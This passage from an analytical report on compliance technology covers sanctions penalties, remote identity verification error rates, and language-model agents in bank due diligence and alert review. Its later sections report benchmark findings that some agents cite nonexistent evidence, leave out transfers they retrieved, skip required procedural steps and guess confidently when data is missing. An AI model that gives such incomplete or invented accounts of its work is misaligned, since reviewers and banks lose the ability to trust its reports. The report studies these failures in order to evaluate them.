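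On those figures, ordinary OFAC penalties would not deter the bank from letting the model clear alerts alone. If OFAC judged the case egregious, the ten payments could cost the bank $3.8 million, and the expected cost of about $755,000 a year would use up most of the saving. In making that judgement, OFAC considers recklessness and what management knew. A bank that had seen results like Huyut's and still let a model clear alerts without checking a sample would find it hard to call the misses accidental. The calculation also leaves out the harm to the public from payments to people under sanctions, and the risk that a single weakness in the model lets through many listed people at once.

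Better matching might change liability more for a credit bureau, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires reasonable procedures, and what is reasonable depends partly on what tools are available. As tools that tell similar names apart become cheap, a bureau will find it harder to defend sending lenders crude matches. In TransUnion's case, however, comparing dates of birth would have removed many of the false matches without a language model.

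## Remote identity verification: the error rates that standards allow

US supervisors accept that transaction monitoring will miss some suspicious payments, but they don't say how many. By contrast, the US government has published numerical limits on errors in online identity checks, probably because laboratories can count these errors. Nobody can count missed money laundering in the same way. In a face-matching test, a laboratory can photograph 1,600 volunteers, compare every face with every other, and know that any match among the 1.3 million pairs is wrong.

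### From a photographed document to a live face

A remote identity check usually has three steps. The software examines the photographed document, compares its portrait with a selfie, and then runs a liveness test, which judges whether a living person is in front of the camera or only a picture, recording or mask.

Face comparison software scores how similar two pictures are and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold, much like name matching in sanctions screening. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly reports as matches. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it fails to match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so testers often set every product to a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and then compare their false non-match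 rates.

A liveness test can accept a fake or reject a real person. Active tests ask the user to do something, such as turn their head, while passive tests only analyse the picture.

### The American limits

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, sets its error-rate limits in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025), which apply to online government services. Banks do not have to follow them, since the Bank Secrecy Act rules only require a bank to form a reasonable belief about who its customer is.

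| Error | NIST's limit |
|---|---|
| Forged document accepted | 10 percent |
| Genuine document rejected | 10 percent |
| Different person's face matched | 1 in 10,000 |
| Right person's face not matched | 1 in 100 |
| Fake face passes the biometric check | Under 7 percent |
| Real person fails the liveness test | No number |
| Face matching for one group compared with everyone | At most 25 percent worse |
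| AI-made or altered image not detected | No number, but a duty to test and disclose |

NIST limits how often a fake face can both pass the liveness test and match the portrait on the document, a measure it calls the impostor attack presentation accept rate. NIST sets no corresponding limit for real people who fail the liveness test, so a vendor could meet every limit in the table with a liveness test that rejects a fifth of honest applicants.

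The 25 percent rule covers sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance. If the software fails to match 0.6 percent of all genuine users, it may fail to match no more than 0.75 percent of those in any one group. The firm must use the same matching threshold for everyone. Independent laboratories must test the face matching and attack detection periodically, and the provider must publish the results.

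A provider may also search each new face against everyone already enrolled, to catch people who register twice. At most 1 search in 1,000 may produce a false hit, and a person must review any hit before the provider rejects the applicant. About 0.7 percent of Americans are identical twins, so a hit could be the applicant's twin.

### European duties without numbers

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, published its *Guidelines on the use of Remote Customer Onboarding Solutions* in 2022. Unlike NIST's standard, the guidelines are written for banks and other financial firms, and they set no permitted error rates. A firm must ensure that copies of documents are reliable and that its software reads them accurately and consistently, according to Mondaq's *EBA publishes guidelines on remote customer onboarding*. The person on screen must match the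 document, and any biometric data must be distinctive enough to identify one person. If no employee takes part, the firm must also use a liveness test and strong, reliable matching algorithms.

The guidelines are more detailed about what happens after an error. A firm must test a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, and review the customers affected if it finds a fault. The duty to review affected customers addresses the kind of failure that took Coinbase Europe so long to deal with, which NIST's percentages do not cover. But a European bank whose software rejects 12 percent of genuine passports cannot tell from the guidelines whether that is too many. The EU's AI Act does not settle this either, because its list of high-risk biometric systems excludes software that only confirms a claimed identity.

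### One million applicants

Suppose one million people apply, 10,000 of them impostors (an invented share), and every check performs exactly at NIST's limit. The document check rejects 10 percent of the 990,000 honest applicants, or 99,000 people. The face comparison then rejects 1 percent of the rest, or 8,910 people. Together, the two checks reject about 108,000 honest applicants, or 10.9 percent. If the liveness test also rejects 5 percent of the remaining honest applicants, the total rises to about 152,000.

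How many impostors get through depends on the type of fraud. If 10,000 impostors present someone else's genuine document with their own face, the face comparison accepts about one. If they all use a fake of the document holder's face, up to 700 pass. If they all present forged documents with their own portraits, the document check accepts 1,000, and the face comparison rejects only about ten of those because their faces match the portraits.

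A firm that advertises the 1-in-10,000 figure could still accept nearly a tenth of forged documents, so the figure is a poor measure of how safe the whole process is. The best protection is to check the details with the authority that issued the document, because even a good forgery does not create an entry in that authority's records.

Even if the impostors used forged documents, the checks would reject about 9,000 of them alongside the 108,000 honest people, so 92 percent of those rejected would be honest. If errors on the two tries are independent, allowing a second try cuts the number of honest people failing the document check from 99,000 to 9,900, but raises the number of forged documents accepted from 1,000 to 1,900. A second try does not help honest people if the software cannot read their state's new licence, because the check will fail every time.

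### What independent tests found

The Department of Homeland Security tested all three steps separately in its Remote Identity Validation Rally, held between July 2025 and January 2026. Vendors submitted their products under code names.

Face matching did best. The department tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers and three smartphone models. According to Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, the rally's minimum standard allowed a false match rate of 0.05 percent and a false non-match rate of 5 percent, while its higher goals were 0.01 and 1 percent, the same as NIST's limits. Ten systems met the minimum and five met the goals. Paravision, one of the five, had 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons. But according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, three vendors' systems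 failed to match more than half of genuine users, possibly because of how they were configured or how they processed the images.

Document checks did worst. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), from a company that sells such checks, reports a sample of more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. Only one of the seven systems met the rally's minimum standard for both catching forgeries and accepting genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected 0.6 percent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 percent of forgeries, more than NIST allows. Another rejected over 97 percent of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10 percent of forgeries, so a forgery was at least three times as likely to pass as a genuine document.

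Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported that only four of 18 liveness detection systems met the Remote Identity Validation Rally's standard for stopping attacks. Paravision's passive test accepted 1.7 percent of attacks and rejected under 0.5 percent of real people. Idemia's active test accepted 3.3 percent of attacks, rejected 4.8 percent of real people and took 23 seconds. Another active test stopped every attack but exceeded the 5 percent limit on rejecting real people by one percentage point.

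These tests took place at a federal facility, and people at home have worse light and older phones. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) had 3,991 people across the United States try five complete commercial products on their own phones. The products rejected between 10.5 and 53.1 percent of genuine users. Even the lowest rate is about what NIST's limits for documents and faces allow together. The true rates could be higher, because the study left out people who gave up partway. The data are from 2023 and 2024, and products have probably improved since, but the whole process probably still has a higher error rate than the matching algorithm alone.

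NIST's continuing evaluations cover only the algorithms, which have improved greatly. *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation (Grother, 2026), describes two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while two from 2024 and 2025 matched them at a threshold that would wrongly match fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers. Grother advises buyers to write regular upgrades into their contracts. That is sound advice, although each upgrade means testing the system again.

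A buyer should be more careful with accuracy figures from public collections of photographs. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (November 2026) found that when some of the same people appear in the training and test photographs, accuracy at low false match rates can look about ten times better than it is. The study also examined one widely used collection with 15.6 million comparisons between strangers. These comparisons involve only about 3,500 people, so they provide much less independent evidence than 15.6 million separate tests would. The collection can support a claim of 1 false match in 10,000, but not 1 in a million. NIST avoids the overlap by keeping its test photographs private.

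### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

The two kinds of face-matching error have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches mostly come from poor photographs, such as an underexposed picture of a dark-skinned person. Better cameras and lighting reduce these errors. False matches occur even with perfect photographs, because some faces are alike and because the algorithm may have been trained on too few faces of a certain kind.

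Grother reports that, at one fixed threshold, an algorithm wrongly matched two men aged 20 to 35 about once in 24,000 comparisons when both were born in Poland, and about once in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana. The overall rate at that threshold was lower, at 1 in 33,000, because most pairs of strangers differ in age, sex or origin and are easy to tell apart.

Homeland Security found the same effect. For the median system in its rally, impostors of similar age, sex and race were about 11 times as likely to match as random strangers. Shufti, which met the rally's main goals, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 1 in 5,000, which is twice NIST's general limit.

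Whether such a system complies with the 25 percent rule depends heavily on how the tester measures false match rates. If the overall rate comes from random pairs and each group's rate from pairs within the group, hardly any algorithm could pass. A vendor can raise its threshold until even the worst group's rate is well below 1 in 10,000, and with the best algorithms this rejects few additional genuine users. But the ratio between groups would remain, so the vendor could still break the relative limit with almost no false matches. For false matches, an absolute limit for every group would be better for security.

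The relative limit makes more sense for people who are wrongly rejected, but it is hard to verify. Telling a rate of 0.75 percent from 0.6 percent takes roughly 10,000 people in each group, by the usual two-standard-deviation rule. Fatima and colleagues had 576 people with the darkest skin tones. They could say with confidence only that one of the five products rejected Black and darker-skinned people more often than its average of 15.8 percent, by more than 5.5 percentage points. Another product rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander users less often than its average. The product they judged fair had an average rejection rate of 10.5 percent, and their test would have allowed a group's rate to reach 15 percent, over 40 percent higher.

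Error rates also vary with age. In the department's earlier tests, active liveness checks wrongly rejected 9 percent of people aged 18 to 45 and 20 percent of those aged 46 and over, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Paravision, which sells a passive system, reported that some active systems in the 2025 rally also made more errors with older users.

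### When the impostor chooses

An error rate measured on a fixed sample predicts fairly well what will happen to honest applicants, because they don't change their behaviour in response to the software. It is a less reliable guide to impostors, because a fraudster who gets through once will try the same thing again and may tell others.

Suppose a laboratory tests document-checking software on 20 kinds of forgery in equal numbers. The software catches every forgery of 19 kinds and none of the 20th. Its error rate is 5 percent, half of what NIST allows. Once criminals find the kind that works and stop using the others, the same software has an error rate of 100 percent.

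NIST's document limit pools all forgeries into one rate, so a low error rate on easy forgeries can hide a high one on hard forgeries. The international method it prescribes for liveness tests avoids this by calculating a separate rate for each type of attack. In the earlier Homeland Security tests, the median system accepted 2 percent of one class of simple attacks, but one system accepted 88 percent of them. A fraudster who can choose among banks will look for one that uses a system that weak. Laboratories also can't test types of attack they haven't seen yet.

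This is probably why NIST sets no maximum error rate for detecting AI-made forgeries. These include invented or altered faces in pictures and video, forged images of documents, and "morphs", single portraits that resemble two people. Providers must test their detection software on the forgeries available to them and record which kinds they tried and how many the software missed. If asked, they must give those figures to the agencies that use their services. NIST recommends that people also review the software's decisions, and concedes that even live capture and liveness tests cannot stop every forgery.

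There are few official figures on how common such forgeries are. FinCEN warned banks in November 2024 that suspicious activity reports describing suspected deepfakes had been increasing since 2023, but it gave no count. The rally's document results are the nearest official measurement of detection. The rally's forgeries came through a federal investigations laboratory, so they may not resemble what criminals now generate. Grother reports that software examining only a portrait can spot morphs made by a program it was trained on, but does poorly with new methods. The software handles new methods better when it also has a live picture of the person, which a remote identity check normally provides.

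A firm can also make repeated fraud attempts harder. NIST requires providers to monitor how well their fraud checks work, and recommends looking for many applications made in a short time or from one device. It also requires providers to send a notice to a confirmed address or phone number after each successful check, with instructions for anyone who did not apply. Replies from these people can reveal some of the impostors that every automatic test missed.

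### Staff as the second check

Many firms send doubtful face comparisons to an employee, but the employee may not see the difference either. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, including pairs of strangers that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. The volunteers accepted as the same person 8.5 percent of the false matches made at a loose security setting, with a false match rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. They accepted 21 percent of those made at a setting 100 times stricter, because a strict algorithm leaves only the most convincing lookalikes.

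Strict settings still let fewer strangers through, even when reviewers accept a larger share of the false matches. With a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 and reviewers who accept 8.5 percent of false matches, about 1 stranger in 12,000 gets through. With a rate of 1 in 100,000 and reviewers who accept 21 percent, about 1 in 480,000 does. This is a reason not to count on staff to make up for a weak algorithm.

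The volunteers also recognised only 67 percent of genuine pairs as the same person. "Not sure" counted as a rejection, and Edakoth and colleagues had picked the genuine pairs that the algorithms scored as least similar, so ordinary customers would be rejected less often. Still, a bank that had untrained staff check every match could turn away more honest people than its software does. The volunteers' error rates on false matches differed nearly twofold between algorithms that were about equally accurate on their own. They did not know what the algorithm had decided. Bank staff usually would, which might make them more likely to agree with it. NIST requires staff who compare faces to be trained and to be reassessed every year.

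### Rejected and locked out

NIST requires providers to offer applicants an easy-to-find way to contest a failed check. It sets no deadline and no target for how many complaints providers must resolve. People wrongly rejected by software have had to rely on other laws.

The best-known British case concerned Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who began delivering for Uber Eats in 2019. The app required couriers to take selfies, which Microsoft software compared with their profile pictures. In 2021, after repeated requests for selfies, Uber removed him from the platform, citing "continued mismatches". He sued for race discrimination in an employment tribunal, with support from the Equality and Human Rights Commission and a couriers' union.

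Under Britain's Equality Act, a practice that puts people of one race at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it as a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. The claimant does not have to prove intent, so a difference in error rates between groups, like the one Fatima and colleagues measured, would be important evidence. The tribunal refused to throw out the case against Uber, but Uber settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum before the final hearing, so no judge decided whether the software discriminated. Uber denied that automated face checks were the reason the claimant had temporarily lost access, and said that people review such decisions. The Commission was concerned that he had not been given a clear way to challenge the decision.

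In the United States, the largest sums have come from a law that regulates consent rather than accuracy. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and get written consent before it collects someone's face or fingerprint data. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The state's Supreme Court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that people can sue without showing further harm, and in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) that each scan is a separate violation. White Castle, a restaurant chain that used employees' fingerprints, estimated that it could owe over $17 billion. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2024 to limit damages to one award per person.

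A verification company that forgets the consent form for one million applicants nationwide could owe $37 million for negligence or $185 million for recklessness, even if it identifies every applicant correctly. This assumes that about 37,000 of them live in Illinois. Banks are largely safe because the Act exempts financial institutions covered by federal financial privacy law, but their vendors are more exposed. Jumio, which compares selfies with identity documents for other companies, agreed to pay $7 million to settle one such suit in 2020.

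## Language-model agents for due diligence and alert review

Since 2025, banks have begun to use language-model agents for several consecutive steps of due diligence and alert review. These agents are large language models that work through a task step by step, using tools such as search engines and databases. The models in the sanctions tests answered one question about one pair of records, whereas an agent also chooses which documents to open, what to look up next and when the file is complete. In most of the systems that firms have described, staff still make the final decision, so reliability depends heavily on whether they notice the agent's mistakes.

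### What firms have deployed

Bank of Singapore (2025), a private bank owned by the Singaporean group OCBC, uses agents to write source-of-wealth reports, which explain how a rich customer got their money. Relationship managers, the bankers who look after these customers, used to read hundreds of pages of tax notices, company filings and payslips for each report. The bank says writing a report now takes one hour instead of ten days. The manager corrects the draft, and an internal team then reviews it.

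In July, OCBC (2026) announced a wider system, HELIOS, which gathers and checks most of the information on a prospective customer before a banker makes contact. The group aims to open private banking accounts in 15 business days, half the industry median. Bankers and reviewers remain accountable for judgements and decisions. HELIOS also passes sales leads from the compliance department to the bankers. This is in tension with the usual separation of sales and compliance checks, because a department that proposed a customer has a reason to clear them.

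Goldman Sachs has been working with Anthropic engineers to develop agents that use Anthropic's Claude model for client vetting and trade accounting. In February 2026 the bank's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, called the work early-stage and expected a launch "soon", according to OODA Loop's *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic's AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles*. Rule-based software would keep handling standard cases, and the agents would take exceptions, such as an identity document close to expiry. In American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, Argenti described agents that judge whether a file needs another document, or whether a spouse who co-owns a company needs a separate check. People would stay involved, but he expected the same team to handle five to ten times as many cases.

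That would mean spending 80 to 90 percent less time on each case. The payments company Stripe has measured a much smaller gain from a system it already uses. *Production-grade AI agents for financial compliance* (Phillippi and Cui, 2026) reports that agents cut reviewers' handling time by 26 percent, which lets each reviewer handle about 35 percent more cases. Staff, who make the final decisions, rated the agents' help useful more than 96 percent of the time, though a useful answer can still be wrong.

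Amazon has gone further by letting agents make final decisions when it screens its roughly two billion daily transactions for sanctions and similar risks. Matching software and a machine-learning filter remove most candidates, and agents investigate and decide the rest. Amazon says people step in only in rare cases, such as when the evidence is insufficient. But AWS News Feed's *How Amazon uses AI agents to support compliance screening* (2025) reports that agents settle 60 percent of cases, which would make the exceptions fairly common. It also reports a recall of 100 percent, meaning the agents missed no true matches. By the 3/n rule, even if the agents missed none of 100 true matches, their miss rate could still be almost 3 percent, so the figure means little without the number of true matches in the test.

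JP Morgan may also have to handle routine cases without a person. According to WatersTechnology's *How banks are utilizing new AI forms in their KYC process*, the bank planned to have an agent-run onboarding system in production by the end of April and expected it to cut a process of up to five days to less than a minute. Nobody can read a due diligence file that quickly, so any human review would have to happen later or cover only some of the files.

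KPMG's *Scaling agentic AI in financial compliance* says regulators won't accept AI as the final actor on a case, but it also reports that agents are eliminating 80 to 90 percent of false sanctions alerts. These claims are hard to reconcile, because an agent that eliminates an alert has made the final decision on it. The OCC's order against Community Federal suggests that regulators' position is less absolute, since the OCC criticised flaws in the program that closed the bank's alerts but did not forbid automatic closing.

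It is hard to say how many banks use agents in this way. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) found nearly half of banking organisations piloting agents early in the year, and PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* gives a similar figure. But a pilot may involve only a handful of staff. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises scepticism about banks' claims because the industry has no clear definition of adoption and no agreed way to measure the return.

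### One wrong digit in a due diligence file

In a variation on the machine-parts importer example, a holding company owns the 30 percent stake. Ms Lind, the shareholder with 20 percent, also owns half of the holding company, and another investor owns the other half. She therefore holds 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 35 percent of the importer, above the 25 percent at which she counts as a beneficial owner.

Suppose a bank prepares the file with a system like Bank of Singapore's, which Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2025) describe in *Agentic AI's generation gap*. A coordinating agent divides the task among about ten specialised agents. One reads scanned documents, another compares the customer's declared income or holdings with what the bank would expect for that profession, and another writes the memo and records the source of each fact.

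The reading agent opens a poor scan of the holding company's register and misreads "50%" as "5%". The system then calculates Ms Lind's share as 20 + 0.05 × 30 = 21.5 percent and leaves her off the list of beneficial owners. The sanctions check and the news search use that list, so neither covers her. The wealth check finds nothing odd, because the people it covers are who they claim to be, and the risk score comes out low. The memo names the remaining owners, explains the calculation and cites the register.

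Only the first step went wrong, and every later step worked correctly on what it received. If the agent had failed to open the register, the memo would have had a visible gap. Instead, the memo is complete and consistent, so a manager who proofreads it won't see the error, and software that checks whether the cited document exists won't detect it either. To find the error, the manager would have to open the register and check that one number.

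A simple program could have caught the mistake, because the owners' stakes in the holding company should add up to 100 percent and here they add up to 55. In the American Banker article, Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, recommends checks of this kind along with human review. They work well for totals, dates and identity numbers, but they can't show whether a spouse's stake calls for a separate check. They also can't help if the agent never opened the holding company's register.

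Software can test how well a model reads documents before the model is used. Bank of Singapore, for example, runs about 1,000 automated questions on each new model before switching to it. These tests can show whether the new model reads documents worse than the old one, but only for the types of document the questions cover.

### What a news search can lose

Due diligence on riskier customers usually includes an adverse media search, which looks for reports linking the customer to crime. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent built for this at the University of Luxembourg. The agent searches the web for a name, reads the top ten results, scores each page on three questions and combines the evidence into a risk score from 0 to 1. The researchers tested it on four groups of people, using three fast,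 inexpensive models (Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-Mini). Newer models have since overtaken all three.

| Group | Average risk score, by model |
|---|---|
| Leading computer scientists | 0.015 to 0.029 |
| Holders of prominent public office | 0.063 to 0.087 |
| People on financial regulators' watchlists | 0.167 to 0.179 |
| People under US sanctions | 0.730 to 0.863 |

The agent's average scores put the groups in the right order. But a bank can find sanctioned people by checking the list, without an agent. The agent is supposed to find people who are on no list, and the closest test of this is the watchlist group, people whom regulators have warned about, fined or banned. Their average score is much closer to the computer scientists' than to the sanctioned group's. Some watchlist entries are minor, so low scores may be right for many of them, but the average doesn't show how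 many serious cases the agent missed. Even for sanctioned people, an average of 0.73 could mean that most scored fairly high, or that 27 percent scored 0 and the rest scored 1.

The search misses any report that is outside the first ten results or not in English. The agent can also confuse people who share a name, because it asks the model how confident it is that a page describes "a person named" X, and a page about a different X fits that description. The computer scientists were an easy group in this respect, because prolific researchers have many web pages of their own. For a customer with a common name and no public profile, all ten pages may be about other people.

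The system also averages the ten pages' scores on each question. If one page about a fraud conviction scores 0.9 and the other nine are harmless and score 0, the average is 0.09. The final score uses the individual pages too, so it may still reflect the conviction, but a reviewer who sees only the averages would miss it.

### Sorting alerts with and without evidence

An agent that reviews alerts has to pick out the ones that deserve an investigator, which Merrill's point score did badly. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) compared six methods on artificial data, including 20,000 alerts from a generator fitted to the records of the Danish bank Spar Nord. It scored each method's escalations by precision, recall and F1, the measure Smith and colleagues used for sanctions matches.

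F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is close to the lower of the two, so a method has a high F1 only if both are high. If 10 percent of alerts were suspicious, a program that escalated every alert would have a recall of 100 percent but an F1 of only 0.18.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 78% | 0.29 |
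| Model trained on alert statistics | 42% | 66% | 0.51 |
| Model trained on the network of payments | 46% | 71% | 0.56 |
| Language model without retrieved evidence | 31% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 49% | 73% | 0.59 |
| Retrieved evidence plus counterfactual checks | 53% | 75% | 0.62 |

Without retrieval, the language model saw only a summary of the alert and some of the transactions, and it did worse than older machine-learning methods. With retrieval, the system also fetched the bank's policies, the customer's file and similar past cases. The model had to cite an item for each claim, and a program rejected answers that cited missing items or got amounts or dates wrong. The counterfactual checks then changed or removed a fact the model had given as its reason, to see whether its recommendation changed as it should.

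Evidence improved the written explanations even more than the decisions. Without retrieval, 38 percent of the model's citations pointed to items that did not exist, compared with 2 percent for the full method. About 12 percent of the full method's sentences still cited evidence that did not contain the facts they stated. When Torres and colleagues removed a key item, the full method adjusted its explanation and decision properly 76 percent of the time. A reviewer who trusts explanations because they have citations will sometimes trust one that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

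As in sanctions screening, a method can have a higher F1 and still miss more suspicious alerts. Suppose 1,000 alerts are truly suspicious. The fixed rules escalate about 4,330 alerts and find 780 of the suspicious ones. The full method escalates about 1,415 and finds 750. It cuts the investigators' work by two-thirds and more than doubles the F1, but misses 30 more suspicious alerts. That may well be worthwhile, particularly if the investigators use the time saved to examine the remaining alerts more closely, but a bank would have to justify it to its supervisor.

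Torres and colleagues did not name the models they tested, describing them only as a large general-purpose model and a smaller, cheaper one. Current models may therefore perform much better than the reported levels. The finding that giving the model evidence helps will probably hold up longer than those levels.

### Following stolen money

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 24 real cryptocurrency incidents from 2018 to 2025. The agent began each case with an average of 14 known transfers and had up to 50 rounds to query the Ethereum blockchain, where every transfer is public. It then submitted a list of the transfers it considered part of the laundering, and Fu and colleagues compared this list with earlier researchers' labels for the same cases.

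On average, 81 percent of the transfers the agent submitted were correct, and it found 60 percent of the relevant ones. Its average F1 score was 0.58, and it scored above 0.70 in 15 of the 24 cases.

These averages count every case equally. The three largest cases, Upbit, Bybit and PlusToken, contain 98 percent of all the relevant transfers, and the agent recovered less than 2 percent of them in each case. Across all 24 cases combined, it recovered about 1.7 percent. The combined figure is a harsh measure, because no agent could list the Upbit case's 431,719 relevant transfers one at a time in 50 rounds, and a working investigator would use a program for that. But the agent stopped and submitted an answer in each of the three largest cases.

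In the Bybit case, the agent submitted 2,085 transfers, of which 94 percent were correct, but it missed about 197,000 others. A reviewer who checked a sample of the submitted transfers against the blockchain would have concluded that the work was excellent, because the missing transfers were not on the list.

The agent also left out relevant transfers that its queries had returned. In the BadgerDAO case, it retrieved all 189 relevant transfers but submitted six, only one of which was right. Fu and colleagues ran four OpenAI models three times each on the Bybit case. Each model retrieved between 0.9 and 2.2 percent of the relevant transfers. GPT-6 Astra submitted about half of the ones it retrieved, while the three versions of GPT-5.6 submitted less than 5 percent. Some omissions were reasonable. In the Lendf.Me case, 192 of the 193 relevant transfers that the agent retrieved but left out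 had a value of zero. Fu and colleagues suggest that agents keep a record of the branches they did not explore and the transfers they excluded. Such a record would help a reviewer more than a longer explanation of what the agent included.

### The right result by the wrong procedure

Under the programme standard, examiners tolerate a wrong decision more readily if the bank followed a sound process. If an agent skips a required step, the bank loses this protection even when the agent's conclusion is correct. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades the result and the procedure separately.

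In one task, a customer complains that a cash machine gave out $60 but took $100 from the account. The agent should file a dispute. The bank requires customers to confirm such complaints in writing. When a customer complains orally, Regulation E, a US rule, requires the bank to tell them this and give them the address for the confirmation. An agent that files the dispute correctly but omits the notice leaves the same database entry as one that does everything right.

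The test has 120 tasks of this kind in banking, insurance, health care, telecommunications, utilities and government benefits. Another language model plays the customer. Fixed rules check things like the order of steps, and a further model judges the wording, such as whether the agent made a misleading promise. The agent fails the procedure if it fails any check.

Seven models attempted every task once. They got the right result in 69.3 percent of the 840 attempts, but also followed the procedure in only 13.8 percent. The gap was widest in banking, where 94.3 percent of the 140 attempts had the right result and only 5.7 percent, or eight attempts, also followed the procedure. A bank that tested its agent only by checking the resulting records would have thought it nearly ready.

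Overly strict grading does not seem to explain the low figure. On 120 attempts by one model, the automatic judge passed 33 and a human expert passed 27, so the judge was slightly more lenient than the expert. This comparison is limited because Yu and colleagues had used the same attempts to develop the judge, and the expert was a software engineer, not a lawyer. Failing a check does not necessarily mean breaking the law, because some checks cover the researchers' own rules for submitting requests.

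Ordinary code would not prevent most of the failures. The test's software already stopped agents from submitting a request before the customer had confirmed it. Of the 466 attempts with the right result but the wrong procedure, the model judged that 428 failed on what the agent told the customer or left out. The other 38 failed only on fixed rules.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 did best, following the whole procedure and getting the right result in 20.8 and 21.7 percent of attempts, respectively. The much older GPT-4o mini did so in 2.5 percent. Models newer than the seven tested probably do better, and a bank can also train or instruct an agent to follow its own procedures. But the test shows that a bank has to grade an agent's procedure separately from its result.

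### Whether the same file gets the same answer

Yu and colleagues ran each task once per model, and Fu and colleagues ran most cases once. A single run does not show whether the agent would succeed again. Researchers measure this consistency with a score often written pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k repeats of a task, averaged over all the tasks. If the agent's chance of success on a task is p, its chance of succeeding on all k repeats is p to the power k.

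Suppose two agents each prepare 90 percent of due diligence files correctly. Agent A has a 90 percent chance of success on every file. Agent B always gets nine kinds of file right and always gets a tenth kind wrong, such as files on companies with a holding company among their owners. Over eight repeats, A's pass^8 is 43 percent (0.9^8) and B's is 90 percent.

A is safer than B for a bank that runs every file twice, even though B looks far more reliable. A's two runs disagree on 18 percent of files, which go to staff, and both are wrong on only 1 percent. B's two runs always agree, so no files go to staff, and 10 percent are wrong. A high pass^k is therefore reassuring only when the agent's average accuracy is also very high. Customers might reasonably object to A, however, because it could reject one importer and accept an identical one the next day.

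Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness to small changes in the task, failures that users can predict, and limits on how much harm a failure does. In the example above, B would be quite usable if the bank knew which kind of file to keep away from it, so the bank needs predictability as well as consistency. Current models fall between A and B, since Kelly and colleagues found some errors that recurred on every try and others that varied.

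### Guessing when the answer is missing

An agent can also protect the bank by reporting when it can't determine an answer. If the reading agent in the importer's case had marked the blurred number as illegible, a person would have looked at it. Jonathan Pelosi, Anthropic's head of financial services, told American Banker in February that Claude is built to report ambiguous or incomplete data rather than produce a confident, unsupported answer.

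In independent tests, models vary widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and computes how often each model guessed on the ones it could not answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at its highest setting, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

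These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 80 of 100 questions. On the other 20, a model with a rate of 59 percent gives about 12 wrong answers and declines to answer about eight times, while a model with a rate of 4 percent gives about one wrong answer and declines about 19 times. Both have the same number of correct answers, but the first gives a bank about 11 more errors that look like facts, where the second leaves blanks for staff to fill in.

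In the test, models must recall facts from memory, whereas a due diligence agent is normally given the documents, and Torres and colleagues' results suggest that this helps a great deal. So the rates probably overstate how often an agent would invent the contents of a register. They apply more directly to gaps in the file, such as a missing date of birth or an owner whom no document names. A bank that chooses a model by its overall ranking alone could end up with one that tends to invent such missing details.

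### What reviewers catch

Most of the deployed systems rely on staff to catch the agent's errors, and the time this takes limits what the bank saves. A source-of-wealth report at Bank of Singapore draws on roughly 40 documents. A reviewer who spent an hour on the file would have a minute and a half for each document, enough to check a few figures but not to reread it. Rereading them all would eliminate much of the saving.

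People also tend to accept a machine's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to 46 percent. An error is even more likely to get past a banker reviewing a memo, because the radiologists could see the whole image and the banker sees mostly the agent's summary.

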